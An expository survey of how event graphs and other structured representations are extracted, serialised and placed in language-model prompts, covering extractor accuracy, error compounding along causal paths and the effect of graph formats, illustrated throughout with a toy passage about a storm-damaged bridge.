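# Event graphs and other structured representations in language-model prompts, and whether step-by-step reasoning over them helps

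## What a graph in the prompt is meant to add

An event graph is a diagram of what happens in a text. Its points, called nodes, represent events that the text mentions, and the lines between them, called edges, represent relations such as "before" or "causes". Some researchers include these graphs in the prompt, the text given to a large language model, hoping that the model will answer questions about the events more accurately or summarise them more faithfully. Others have the model produce the graph itself before it answers. Both groups assume that the relations between events matter to the task and that a model handles them better when they are stated explicitly.

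### Events, edges and a damaged bridge

*Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs* (Lei and Huang, 2025) defines an event in news as an occurrence or action that an article reports. Its software looks for the single word that signals each event, such as "damaged" or "protested". A link between two events is called an event relation, and the paper uses four kinds. Coreference means that two mentions refer to the same event. A temporal relation gives the order (before, after or overlap), a causal relation covers both causes and preconditions, and a subevent relation makes one event part of another. Other datasets divide causality differently. *TAG-EQA* (Kadam and Ferraro, 2025) uses graphs in which one event "enables" another by supplying a prerequisite or a helpful condition, or "blocks" it by preventing or interrupting it.

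A short passage is enough to show the parts:

> A storm damaged the bridge. The council closed it. Shops lost trade, and their owners protested. The council reopened one lane.

The five events here are the damage, the closure, the loss of trade, the protest and the reopening. A reasonable graph has eight edges between them.

- The damage comes before the closure and causes it.
- The closure comes before the loss of trade and causes it.
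- The loss of trade comes before the protest and causes it.
- The protest comes before the reopening and enables it.

Five events form ten pairs, but the graph needs only four "before" edges because the other six orderings follow from them. If a later sentence mentioned "the shutdown", a coreference edge would link that phrase to the closure. A phrase like "the row over the bridge" would refer to a larger event that includes the protest. If the closure prevented a street market from taking place, a "blocks" edge would link the closure to the market.

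Readers could disagree about the correct graph even for this toy example. The passage has no "because", so every causal edge is an inference. The loss of trade presumably lasted as long as the bridge closure, so the two events could equally be described as overlapping. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) avoids this problem by ordering events only by when they start, which puts the closure first.

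A graph that human annotators made or corrected is a gold graph. An extracted graph comes from a separate trained system, or from an earlier call to a model, with whatever mistakes that involves. The usual score for comparing the two is F1, which combines precision (the share of the system's edges that are right) with recall (the share of the gold edges that the system found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

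If an extractor returns six edges for the bridge passage and four of them match the eight gold edges, precision is 4/6, recall is 4/8 and F1 is about 0.57. F1 also works for classification, with the correct labels in place of the gold edges.

An Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) is a graph of who does what to whom within one sentence, whereas the edges of the bridge graph mostly run from one sentence to another. Banarescu, Bonial and colleagues (2013), in *Abstract Meaning Representation for Sembanking*, illustrate AMR with "The boy wants to go". The graph has nodes for the wanting, the going and the boy, and two edges run to the boy because he does the wanting and would also do the going. Sentences with the same basic meaning are supposed to get the same graph, so "the council closed the bridge" and "the council's closure of the bridge" are represented the same way. AMR leaves out some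 detail, including tense, articles and the distinction between real and imagined events.

### Three procedures under one name

A language model takes in a sequence of words, so a graph must first be written out as text, which is called a textualised graph. Lei and Huang use two tables, one of events and one of relations, while Kadam and Ferraro write a sentence for each edge, such as "the closure enables the protest". Text like this in the prompt is a hard prompt. A soft prompt consists of vectors, lists of numbers that enter the model where the vectors for words would normally go. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, learn these vectors from labelled examples without changing the language model. Lei and Huang include their tables as text and also use a small neural network to compress the same graph into a soft prompt.

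The other component is chain-of-thought, in which a model writes intermediate steps, together called the reasoning trace, before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) elicited these steps by including worked examples in the prompt, and it lists as one advantage that problems with more steps get more computation. Chain-of-thought has since become a standard approach, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

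When a method combines graphs with written steps, "reasoning over a graph" can mean three quite different procedures. The question "Did the closure lead to the protest?" can illustrate them.

In the simplest version, the model is given the passage, the graph's edges and the question, and immediately answers "yes". The output doesn't show any use it makes of the path from closure to lost trade to protest. Kadam and Ferraro test this on yes/no questions, with and without example questions in the prompt. Lei and Huang's summariser also belongs here, despite the "reasoning" in their title, because it takes articles and a graph and directly outputs a summary.

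The prompt can also supply the graph and have the model write steps before it answers, for example that the closure caused the loss of trade and the loss of trade caused the protest, so yes. Kadam and Ferraro have a condition for this too, with traces averaging about 31 tokens (words or pieces of words). But a method's label doesn't reliably show whether the model writes steps. Their sample prompts for this condition instruct the model to answer only "yes" or "no", and the examples in those prompts contain no steps. *Analyzing the Role of Semantic Representations* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls its method AMRCoT, after chain-of-thought, but its translation prompt just adds an AMR to the sentence and asks for the German, so the supplied graph is itself the "intermediate step". Its prompt for judging paraphrases does have the model list what two AMRs share and where they differ before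 it decides.

In the last version, the model itself writes a graph from the passage and then answers. If it does both in one response, the result is a self-made graph. *From Chains to Graphs* (2026) trains models to do this, but its nodes are reasoning steps and its edges show which steps depend on which. *Reasoning with Graphs* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to the text, with nodes for the people and things in the problem. It uses several calls, in which the model drafts a graph, checks it against the problem's conditions, revises it for up to five rounds and then answers using the finished graph. The answering call therefore receives something much like an extracted graph, except that the same model made it.

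The procedures need different comparisons. If a model with a graph and written steps beats a model with neither, the steps alone may explain the gain. If a model does better after writing its own graph, the gain could come from the structure, the extra words or, in Han and colleagues' case, the rounds of checking.

### How a redundant graph could still help

It is a little odd that adding a graph to the prompt should help, because the edges of the bridge graph come from the passage, which the model already has.

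Information theory makes the oddity exact. Call the passage X, the right answer Y, and the graph t(X), where t is whatever procedure turned the passage into a graph. The data processing inequality states that

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. No computation on the passage can raise its information about the answer. A graph that replaces the passage can at best match it and will often fall short, as an AMR without tenses does on a question about when something happened. When the passage stays in the prompt beside the graph, the two together carry exactly as much information as the passage alone.

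The catch is that the inequality assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, drop that assumption. They fix a set V of predictive models that the reader may use, and define H_V(Y|X) as the lowest average surprise at the right answer (formally, the expected value of −log of the probability given to it) that any model in V can reach after seeing X. Usable information is the drop in surprise that X brings:

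I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

Here ∅ stands for seeing nothing. By this measure, processing can create information. The paper's example is an encrypted message, which contains everything the plain text contains but is useless to a reader who cannot break the code. Decrypting the message adds no information in the old sense, but it makes nearly all of the content usable to that reader. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes a feature computed from the input as making existing information more usable. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) extends the theory to what a bounded observer can learn from data, and also finds that computation can create information.

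The sentences in the bridge passage follow the order of events, so a graph would help a current model very little. A newspaper would tell the story backwards, opening with the reopened lane and reaching the storm in the fourth paragraph, and models still make mistakes with that kind of ordering. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models on 360 English narratives, asking them to choose among thirteen possible time relations for every pair of events. The models failed most on flashbacks, where both the story and the list of events put the later event first. An explicit "before" edge would give the model the correct order, so it wouldn't have to infer it. But something has to produce that edge, and a similar model is likely to make the same mistake when it builds the graph.

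Xu and colleagues prove that extra input never lowers usable information, but the proof requires that the reader can ignore input that doesn't help. A fixed language model is not guaranteed to be able to do this, so a wrong or distracting edge in the prompt can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

A graph that the model builds itself can also draw on what the model learned in training. *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery* (2026) includes events that the model predicts in its causal graphs. These nodes go beyond the passage, but they come from knowledge the model already had, and the most likely benefit of writing them down is that it helps the model use that knowledge. Han and colleagues' inferred nodes stay closer to the text. In one of their puzzles, Alice has three sisters and her father's brother has five nephews and nieces, so there must be a fifth child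 the text never mentions, and the checking rounds add that child to the graph.

### What an annotator brings

All of this holds for a graph that depends only on the text. A gold graph also depends on the person who annotated it, so someone who has already read the passage X may still learn something about the answer Y from the gold graph G. That is, I(G; Y|X) can be greater than zero.

The edge from the protest to the reopening shows how. The passage doesn't say whether the protest caused the reopening, made it easier, or just happened first. Under the guidelines in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, annotators choose between direct cause, enablement and no relation, and they may use world knowledge as well as the text, so an annotator with some experience of councils could well choose enablement. *NEST* (2026), which deals with long videos, is stricter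 and requires explicit details of the narrative to support every relation, so a careful annotator would leave the edge out. If the prompt contains the enablement edge, a model asked "Did the protest help to reopen the bridge?" can copy the answer from the graph.

Even trained people with a fifty-page manual disagree over such graphs for single sentences. Banarescu and colleagues had newly trained annotators write AMRs for the same 382 web sentences, and the annotators' agreement was 0.71 on an F-score over the parts of the graph. Experts scored 0.83 on newswire and 0.79 on web text when compared with a consensus version.

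Kadam and Ferraro use gold graphs throughout, so they reasonably call their results an upper bound on the benefit of structured input. Some of that benefit would come from clean structure, which better software might one day supply. The rest would come from a human reading of the passage, which is not available to an extractor given only the text.

### From trained readers to a fixed one

The practice is older than large language models. Glavaš and Šnajder's *Construction and Evaluation of Event Graphs* describes graphs whose nodes are mentions of events and whose edges are temporal and coreference relations. Their *Event Graphs for Information Retrieval and Multi-Document Summarization* (2014) used event graphs to match documents to search queries and to pick sentences for summaries of several documents. Other work used AMRs, which are graphs of a sentence's meaning. In *Toward Abstractive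 Summarization Using Semantic Representations*, Liu, Flanigan and colleagues (2018) turned each sentence of a report into an AMR, merged the graphs, and trained a system to select the part that belonged in a summary. In *Semantic Neural Machine Translation using AMR*, Song, Gildea and colleagues (2019) gave an English-to-German translation system AMRs along with the sentences. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, rose from 23.7 to 25.5. With about a twentieth of the training data, the gain was larger, from 16.0 to 19.2.

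The closest predecessor of the bridge-style graph in a prompt is a classifier that Lei and Huang (2024) trained to find biased sentences in news articles using the same four event relations. Their paper, *Sentence-level Media Bias Analysis with Event Relation Graph*, reports F1 improvements of 5.78% and 12.86% on two datasets.

These gains are real, but in each case the system learned to use the graph during training. Nobody trains an off-the-shelf language model for the graph that turns up in its prompt. Jin and colleagues describe the difference with a two-stage formula:

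p(y|x) = p(r|x) p(y|r)

Here x is the input, r a representation of it and y the output. One procedure, g, turns the text into a representation, and another, h, turns the representation into an answer. The formula assumes that g returns a single representation for each text. If several are possible, one sums the right-hand side over all of them. Their example is arithmetic. "Three hundred eighty-eight plus twelve" and "388+12" are the same sum, but a program that handles the numerals can be much shorter than one that handles the words. If h can be trained, the best representation is the one that allows the simplest h, and there is a good case that AMR simplifies h for language as numerals do for arithmetic.

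With a fixed model there is no h left to choose. The best representation is then the one with the lowest expected error when this particular model reads it:

g* = argmin over g of E[δ(h_LLM(g(x)), y)]

where h_LLM is the language model as it stands and δ counts the error between its output and the right answer y. A model that has spent its training on ordinary prose may well do better with ordinary prose than with a tidier notation, and Jin and colleagues' own AMR experiments mostly point that way. The soft prompt is an attempt to get round the problem, since it trains the representation to suit the frozen model.

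The formula also shows how extraction errors affect the final answers. In an invented example, an extractor gets the edge that a question needs right 80% of the time, and the model answers correctly in 95% of cases when the edge is right and 40% when it is wrong. Overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40, or 84%. If the model scores 85% from the passage alone, adding the graph makes it slightly less accurate. Perfect edges would raise accuracy to 95%. With the same faulty extractor, a model that fell back on the passage whenever an edge was wrong would reach 93%, assuming it answered 85% of those cases correctly.

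## Extracting the event graph and measuring its errors

The extractor in that example got four out of five edges right. Real extractors can be that accurate at detecting events, but they are usually less accurate on temporal and causal relations. Kadam and Ferraro avoid extraction errors by using gold graphs. Anyone who starts from a plain article needs an extractor, and the resulting graph will contain its errors.

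### From event words to edges

Lei and Huang extract their graphs with a series of trained classifiers built on Longformer, a language model for long documents that turns each word into a vector reflecting its context.

The first classifier estimates the probability that each word in an article signals an event. Lei and Huang trained it on MAVEN, a set of 4,480 Wikipedia documents with 118,732 marked event mentions, according to the survey *Event Extraction in Large Language Model* (2025). In the bridge passage it should pick out "damaged", "closed", "lost", "protested" and "reopened". "Storm" is harder, because a storm is also an occurrence. Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Single- to Cross-Document*, count it as an error to mark such nouns as events. In a pilot with GPT-5.2, they also found that the model marked events that were only planned, hypothetical or metaphorical. If the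 passage ended with "the council may reopen a second lane", a node for that reopening would be a mistake.

The software then pairs every event with every other event in the same article, joins their two vectors and passes the result to four classifiers, one for each kind of relation. Each classifier picks the most probable label from a short list, such as "before", "after", "overlap" or "none". Lei and Huang trained the four together on MAVEN-ERE, which adds event relations to MAVEN. The bridge passage has five events, so it needs forty decisions, or sixty if the storm counts as a sixth. Lei and Huang merge "simultaneous", "begins on", "ends on" and "contains" into "overlap", so their graph couldn't show that the loss of trade fell entirely within the closure.

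A ready-made system links mentions of the same event across articles, such as "the council closed the bridge" in one and "the shutdown" in another. Wen and colleagues use these links to copy relations between articles. If the closure caused a loss of trade in one article, they also record "the shutdown" in the other as a cause of that loss. A false link would therefore attach a whole set of edges to the wrong event. To limit the search, they compare events only when the articles are dated within a month of each other and the events have similar wording and shared participants.

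Finally, Lei and Huang give each event one of ten moral labels, such as care, harm, fairness or cheating, or a label for no moral judgement. The classifier that assigns these labels was trained on EMONA, a set of news articles with moral opinions marked event by event.

The components differ greatly in accuracy:

| Component | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event words | 87.3 | 91.8 | 89.4 |
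| Temporal relations | 48.5 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| Causal relations | 58.5 | 54.0 | 56.0 |
| Subevent relations | 53.4 | 42.9 | 46.2 |
| Moral labels | 45.8 | 38.9 | 41.1 |

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Scores for coreference within an article range from 79.6 to 97.7, depending on the measure. The higher scores come partly from credit for leaving unrelated mentions unlinked, which is easy when most events appear only once.

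The average graph covers three articles and has about 26 events, 39 temporal edges, 6 causal edges and 1 subevent edge. If the precision figures from Wikipedia also hold for political news, around 20 of the temporal edges and two or three of the causal edges are wrong. This is a rough estimate, because the figures are averages over labels and precision may differ between the two kinds of text. Adding these graphs still improved Lei and Huang's summaries.

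### An edge the passage does not state

Lei and Huang report that their extractor handles most relations that have an explicit cue but may miss implicit ones. It could easily omit the edge from the protest to the reopening, because the bridge passage never states that relation.

Whether the graph includes an edge may depend on a slight difference in the passage's wording. Suppose the causal classifier gives a probability of 0.48 to "causes", 0.50 to "none" and 0.02 to "caused by". The graph then has no edge. A small rewording could swap the first two probabilities and add the edge. It would look as certain as the edge from the damage to the closure, because the table in the prompt lists only the most probable label.

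Language models tend to err in the other direction. *Zero-Shot Event Causality Identification via Multi-source Evidence Fuzzy Aggregation* (Zeng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes "causal hallucination", in which a model mistakes an association in meaning for a causal link. The basic prompt in the paper's examples asks whether one event "can" cause another. A protest can cause a bridge to be reopened, so a model could answer yes even if the text doesn't say that it did.

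Their remedy is to ask separately whether the first event came first, whether it was necessary for the second and whether it was sufficient. The model answers with probabilities, which the method turns into scores. For necessity the score is

s_nec = n_nec − n_none

where n_nec is the probability that the protest was a precondition of the reopening and n_none the probability that neither event was a precondition of the other. If the model puts these at 0.3 and 0.7, the score is −0.4. Sufficiency, at 0.1 and 0.9, would score −0.8. Only the order of events favours an edge. The method combines the three scores, adjusts the result using some supporting questions and adds an edge only above a threshold, so it would probably leave this one out.

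On three benchmarks, the method beat the next-best approach without labelled training data by 6.2% in F1 and 9.3% in precision. But it requires a cause to make its effect inevitable, and few edges in the bridge graph would meet that standard. For example, the damage didn't make the closure inevitable, since the council could have left the bridge open.

### Choosing the important events first

*Cascading Large Language Models for Salient Event Graph Generation* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is more concerned with trivial events. CAEVO, an older extractor, found an average of 34.7 events in each *New York Times* article, including verbs like "say" and "think", while human annotators chose 8.3. The extra events make the graph less clear and require more computation, because 35 events form 595 pairs and 8 form only 28.

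CALLMSAE has a language model summarise the article and then list the events in the summary, on the assumption that a summary would mention the important events. The annotators selected important events from a shuffled list, half from CAEVO and half from the language model Mixtral. Mixtral's candidates had an F1 of 52.6 against the annotators' selections, and CAEVO's had an F1 of 3.5.

The next prompt contains an unfinished Python program with the events as nodes, and the model completes it by writing one line per edge, such as:

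`temporal_graph.add_edge("council closes bridge", "shops lose trade")`

The model writes the subevent graph first, then the temporal graph with the subevent graph in the prompt, and then the causal graph with both. After each graph, a yes/no prompt checks every edge against the article, and the program deletes any edge that gets a "no". The program then puts the remaining edges back into the code prompt so the model can add missing ones. This continues for up to five rounds, although new edges usually stop appearing after two or three.

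In CALLMSAE, the model might write the edge from the protest to the reopening and then reject it as unsupported during the check. But the same model writes and checks the edge, so an association that led it to write the edge could also lead it to answer "yes" in the check.

Exact matching would be a poor test of these graphs, since a model and an annotator rarely word an event identically. Tan and colleagues instead define the distance between a predicted edge and a gold edge as

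max(D(h₁, h₂), D(t₁, t₂))

where h₁ and h₂ are the events at the start of the two edges, t₁ and t₂ those at the end, and D is the distance between the events' vectors. An algorithm finds the cheapest one-to-one matching, with a cost of 1 for each edge left over, and the final score is 1 for a perfect match.

With Llama 3 70B, CALLMSAE scored 0.327 on temporal edges and 0.295 on causal edges, compared with 0.261 and 0.256 for a prompt that covered one pair of events at a time. Human judges accepted 69% of CALLMSAE's edges and 60% of the pairwise prompt's. Even trained annotators' agreement on relations reached an F1 of only 0.68.

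On temporal edges, the checking rounds raised the precision version of the score from 0.211 to 0.294 but lowered the recall version from 0.601 to 0.509 and the overall score from 0.341 to 0.327. Checking also adds computation, because it takes one model call per edge in every round, while writing a graph takes one call regardless of the number of events. Processing 10,231 articles took about 2,200 machine-hours, or 13 minutes an article.

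Tan and colleagues then used these graphs to train a much smaller model, Flan-T5 with 250 million parameters. It scored 0.362 on temporal edges and 0.343 on causal edges, slightly better than the pipeline that produced its training data. Anyone who needs graphs for a large archive could therefore run the big model on a sample and the small one on the rest.

### Telling the story before drawing the graph

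In *NARRATIVE-OF-THOUGHT*, Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang (2024) give the model a goal, such as "business change", and a shuffled list of events written as functions in a Python class, but no article. The model first writes a short narrative that puts the events in order, then writes the graph's temporal edges as code. The prompt includes five worked examples, each with a narrative that GPT-4 wrote from the correct graph.

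With this method, Llama 3 8B averaged an F1 of 42.2 on three datasets, compared with 24.7 for standard prompting and 30.0 for ordinary chain-of-thought. It still averaged 37.8 without narratives in the examples, so asking for a story accounted for most of the gain over chain-of-thought. Gemma 7B, a weaker model, rose only from 21.7 to 25.2, and without the example narratives it did slightly worse than with standard prompting.

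Fine-tuning is still much more effective than the story method. On the dataset with the most reference points, Llama 3 scored 39.5 with that method and 71.9 after fine-tuning, while people scored 89.3. The graph also does not always follow the story. GPT-4, with some human checking, found 72.8% agreement between the two.

Without a document, the method can only draw on what the model learned in training about how such events usually unfold, which is a risk when the aim is to represent a particular text. A model generating a story about the bridge would naturally put the protest before the reopening. It might do the same even if the article said that the owners protested afterwards, because one lane wasn't enough.

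Eirew, Bar and Dagan (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, apply a similar idea with the article in the prompt. GPT-4o first writes a timeline of the marked events and then labels every pair. They compared this with other procedures on OmniTemp, their set of news summaries in which annotators labelled every pair of selected events:

| Procedure | F1 | Contradictions per document | Seconds per document |
|---|---|---|---|
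| Separate questions for each pair | 67.2 | 29 | 420 |
| Whole graph at once | 62.3 | 10 | 60 |
| Timeline, then whole graph | 68.5 | 7 | 70 |
| Five runs, majority vote | 72.4 | 9 | 350 |
| Five runs, contradictions removed | 74.5 | 0 | 354 |

Asking about each pair of events cost $0.70 a document, while writing the whole graph at once cost $0.03. A timeline gives better results than the pairwise method in a small fraction of the time.

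The last procedure searches for the set of labels that keeps as many votes as possible without a contradiction. Suppose all five runs put the damage before the closure, four put the closure before the protest, and three put the protest before the damage. The majority labels form a cycle, and the procedure would reverse the last one because it has the fewest votes.

A trained extractor was still the most accurate, scoring 80.7 on OmniTemp with help from a large store of commonsense knowledge. A simpler trained extractor without that store scored 73.6, just below GPT-4o's best score. On an older dataset, MATRES, the trained models led by more than 15 points. Some of that lead may come from learning the annotators' habits, since MATRES and another dataset based on the same texts often disagree about which events are simultaneous and which pairs are too vague to order. All these tests supply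 the event mentions, so the scores don't reflect errors in finding events.

Models get worse at writing the whole graph at once as the number of events grows. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, three of the five models filled in at least 96.8% of the table of relations for passages with 8 to 15 events. Above forty events, the same three filled in between 10% and 34%. Most of the lost answers were in rows with one or two symbols too many or too few, and a program that tolerated these errors recovered many of them. The best model's accuracy on the cells it answered also fell, from 82% to 69%. These were cheap models (the entire experiment cost less than nine dollars), and stronger ones may make fewer counting errors.

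Choosing salient events first keeps the graph small enough to avoid most of this trouble, but the graph is then no use for questions about minor events. This selection could also defeat Lei and Huang's purpose, because an event that only one newspaper reports can reveal that paper's slant, and a summary might well leave the event out.

### How errors compound

Many uses of a graph depend on several edges at once. For example, the path from the closure to the loss of trade, then the protest, then the reopening has three edges. If each edge is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the whole path is correct with probability p³. At p = 0.5, which is close to the precision of Lei and Huang's temporal classifier, the path would be correct one time in eight. At the 69% that human judges gave CALLMSAE, it would be correct about one time in three. For the path to be correct 90%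 of the time, each edge would have to be correct 96.5% of the time.

The extractor must also find the four events on the path. If it finds each one independently with probability 0.9, it finds all four 66% of the time, which lowers the chance of recovering the whole path from one in eight to about one in twelve.

Real errors are not independent, however. Without independence, the probability that all three edges are right can be anywhere from max(0, 3p − 2) to p, or from zero to one half when p = 0.5. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* checked whether a model could have derived the relation between two events from two other relations that it had right. This was possible for 66% to 78% of the pairs that the models labelled correctly, but for only 1% to 4% of those they got wrong. This suggests that errors cluster, so the one-in-eight estimate is probably too low for an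 average path and too high for one that runs through a misread flashback.

Clustered errors also limit what a consistency check can repair, because a wrong edge often has wrong neighbours that are consistent with it. The most consistent model in that study gave conflicting answers for only 0.3% of pairs, yet a quarter of its answers were wrong. Forcing its graphs to be consistent changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Eirew and colleagues gained about two points from a similar step, most likely because they could use votes from five runs to identify unreliable edges.

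Stronger models have the same difficulty with causal chains. Wen and colleagues tested several leading models of late 2025 with multiple-choice questions about Chinese news. They left out pairs with obvious cues such as "because" and favoured pairs that GPT-4o had got wrong. Claude 4.5 Opus did best on most tasks. Within a single article, it correctly answered 97% of coreference questions, 83% of subevent questions, 71% of temporal questions and 68% of causal questions.

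Across articles, it was right on 70% of single causal relations and 58% of the time when it had to pick out all the longest valid causal chains from four to six options. GPT-5.2-Pro scored 64% and 44% on the same two tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 56% and 22%. The chain task is scored more strictly because a model has to find every correct chain, but the model chooses from the options given and doesn't have to build a chain from the text.

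## Writing the graph into the prompt

Even a perfect extractor returns only an unordered set of edges. A model reads text in sequence, so someone has to choose the event names, the order of the edges and the notation. Researchers call a rule for making these choices a serialisation. A model may do much better with one serialisation of a graph than with another, even if both contain the same information.

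### Five versions of the bridge graph

Kadam and Ferraro's format has one sentence for each edge. Applied to the bridge graph, it looks like this:

```
The damage comes before the closure.
The damage causes the closure.
The closure comes before the loss of trade.
The closure causes the loss of trade.
The loss of trade comes before the protest.
The loss of trade causes the protest.
The protest comes before the reopening.
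The protest enables the reopening.
```

Grouping the edges by the event they start from removes much of the repetition:

```
damage: before closure; causes closure
closure: before loss of trade; causes loss of trade
loss of trade: before protest; causes protest
protest: before reopening; enables reopening
```

Lei and Huang put events and relations in separate tables, roughly as follows:

```
id | event
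E1 | damage
E2 | closure
E3 | loss of trade
E4 | protest
E5 | reopening

from | relation | to
E1 | before | E2
E1 | causes | E2
E2 | before | E3
E2 | causes | E3
E3 | before | E4
E3 | causes | E4
E4 | before | E5
E4 | enables | E5
```

Nested notation places lists inside other lists. This version uses JSON, a standard format for exchanging data between programs:

```
{"damage": {"before": ["closure"], "causes": ["closure"]},
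 "closure": {"before": ["loss of trade"], "causes": ["loss of trade"]},
 "loss of trade": {"before": ["protest"], "causes": ["protest"]},
 "protest": {"before": ["reopening"], "enables": ["reopening"]}}
```

Tan and colleagues had a model write its edges as lines of Python, and the same style can present a finished graph:

```
G = nx.MultiDiGraph()
G.add_edge("damage", "closure", relation="before")
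G.add_edge("damage", "closure", relation="causes")
G.add_edge("closure", "loss of trade", relation="before")
G.add_edge("closure", "loss of trade", relation="causes")
G.add_edge("loss of trade", "protest", relation="before")
G.add_edge("loss of trade", "protest", relation="causes")
G.add_edge("protest", "reopening", relation="before")
G.add_edge("protest", "reopening", relation="enables")
```

| Version | Characters | What stands close together |
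|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 306 | The two events of each edge |
| Grouped by event | 181 | An event and all its outgoing edges |
| Two tables | 241 | All the event names, then all the relations |
| Nested notation | 261 | An event and all its outgoing edges |
| Code | 464 | The two events of each edge |

Models read text as tokens, and punctuation often takes up tokens of its own. In *KG-LLM-Bench*, Markowitz, Galiya and colleagues (2025) measured how many tokens different formats used for graphs of 200 facts about countries. A plain list of edges took about 2,600 tokens and JSON took 4,500. JSON-LD, a variant for linking data across the web, took 13,500 because it includes full addresses and definitions. It also had the lowest average accuracy over seven models and five tasks, at 34%, versus 42% for ordinary JSON. The plain list came close to JSON's accuracy with about three-fifths of the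 tokens.

The names in the bridge graph are short, but a real event may need a phrase like "council closes bridge to heavy vehicles", and repeating such phrases makes the prompt much longer. In a graph of the average size in Lei and Huang's work (26 events and 46 edges, not counting coreference), a sentence for each edge would name each event three or four times on average. With two tables, each name appears once, but the model has to look up both codes to interpret a line like "E3 | causes | E4".

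Grouping by event helps most with questions that follow the direction of the edges. The whole answer to "What did the closure lead to?" is on the closure's line, but if the closure had five causes, they would be on five different lines. In every format Markowitz and colleagues tried, models were better at finding the node with the most outgoing edges, which were listed together, than the node with the most incoming edges, which were scattered through the prompt.

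### Labels, structure and syntax

*Lost in Serialization* (Herbst, Karbevska et al., 2026) divides a serialisation into node labelling, computational structure and syntax. Labelling is the choice of node names, such as "closure", "E2" or "4" for the closure. Computational structure is how the edges are arranged and ordered, for example as a list of pairs or as a list of neighbours for each node. Syntax is the surface notation. Moving from the sentences above to the Python code changes the syntax but not the structure, while moving from sentences to groups changes both.

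If ℓ is one labelling of a graph G, S(G, ℓ) the resulting text and T the task, an ideal reader would satisfy

LLM(T, S(G, ℓ)) = LLM(T, S(G, ℓ′))

for every other labelling ℓ′, at least when the answer doesn't itself contain a label. Graph neural networks, which compute directly on nodes and edges, meet this condition by design. Language models don't. There are 5! = 120 ways to number the five bridge events and 8! = 40,320 ways to order the eight edge sentences, which makes more than 4.8 million prompts for one small graph. A model could in principle give different answers to any two of them.

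Changes in structure, unlike renumbering the nodes, can make the task harder by adding work. Finding everything connected to the closure means reading one line if the edges are grouped by node, but scanning the whole list if they are in random order.

Herbst and colleagues tested this on 49 kinds of graph puzzle, such as finding a shortest path or counting edges, with 100 graphs for each. They used six models. Two were ordinary Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and two were G1 models, which other researchers had made by fine-tuning those Qwen models on the same family of puzzles. The other two were OpenAI's gpt-oss models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters and no special training on graphs. The experiment took more than 1.5 million runs, partly because many prompts came in ten random versions. They turned off random sampling so that they could trace a difference between two answers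 to the serialisation.

Fine-tuning made answers steadier under relabelling but did not remove the models' sensitivity to labels. On puzzles with numerical answers, the fine-tuned G1 models gave less varied answers across ten relabellings than the Qwen models did. Herbst and colleagues attribute most of this to G1 being right more often, since a model that always finds the correct number has no variation. But relabelling also lowered G1's average accuracy more than Qwen's. In one node-matching puzzle, the answer under the original labels always split the nodes into two unbroken runs of numbers, such as 1 to 8 and 9 to 19. G1 had apparently learned that pattern, and its score dropped when new labels broke it up.

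It made the models clearly more sensitive to structure. Shuffling a sorted list of edges hurt G1 most, probably because a node's neighbours were no longer together. Shuffling a list of neighbours did less harm, since each node's neighbours stay on one line in any order. An adjacency matrix, a grid with a 1 for each connected pair of nodes and a 0 for every other pair, often led to large drops in performance. The grid grows with the square of the number of nodes, so Lei and Huang's average graph would need 676 cells for each kind of relation, nearly all zeros.

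The choice of notation had a similar effect. Across four notations, the standard deviation of accuracy averaged about 10 points for the G1 models, 6 for the Qwen models, 5.4 for the smaller gpt-oss model and 3.5 for the larger one. The G1 models did best on average with the notation they were trained on. The larger gpt-oss model scored 88% with three of the four notations.

The fourth notation, code for a library called PyG, caused most of G1's variation. It lists the starting points of all the edges in one row and the end points in another. In a sample prompt with 33 undirected edges, each row has 66 numbers. The two ends of an edge are therefore 66 numbers apart, which few people could read reliably either.

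Size is probably not the only reason the gpt-oss models were steadier. They come from a different developer and were trained differently, and a model that is right 88% of the time has less room to vary. Among the Qwen models, the 7-billion-parameter model was hardly any steadier than the 3-billion one.

The order of the edges can matter about as much as the notation. *Can Graph Descriptive Order Affect Solving Graph Problems with LLMs?* (2024) compared random order with breadth-first order, which starts at one node, lists its edges, then moves on to its neighbours' edges. When the question was whether two nodes were connected, the score was 89.4% with breadth-first order and 78.4% with random order. Models trained on graphs can also be sensitive to order. In an example from *GraphSOS* (2025), one such model classified a node correctly with one order and incorrectly with another.

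### When the labels mean something

In most of these puzzles the nodes are just numbers, but event names have meanings, so the model may already have learned how "protest" and "reopening" tend to be related.

*CausalGraph2LLM* (Sheth, Fatemi and Fritz, 2024) comes closer to event graphs. It tested seven encodings of cause-and-effect graphs on models including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. One question asked for mediators, which are variables that pass an effect along, as the loss of trade does between the closure and the protest. Mistral, a small model, had an F1 of 0.21 on this question with JSON and 0.46 with two languages designed for describing graphs. The adjacency matrix generally did worst. The JSON version listed the causes of each variable, which is the reverse of the grouping used for the bridge graph. All the models did relatively well on questions about causes in that format, which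 shows that the best arrangement depends on the question.

Sheth and colleagues also compared random labels with meaningful ones, using standard graphs about car insurance and intensive care. Meaningful names improved performance, but they also led GPT-4 to produce more false positives when listing a variable's effects in the insurance graph, because it assumed causal links that the graph didn't contain. Scores fell when the researchers reversed the arrows so that the graph contradicted common sense. A model might likewise assume the edge from the protest to the reopening even if the graph left it out.

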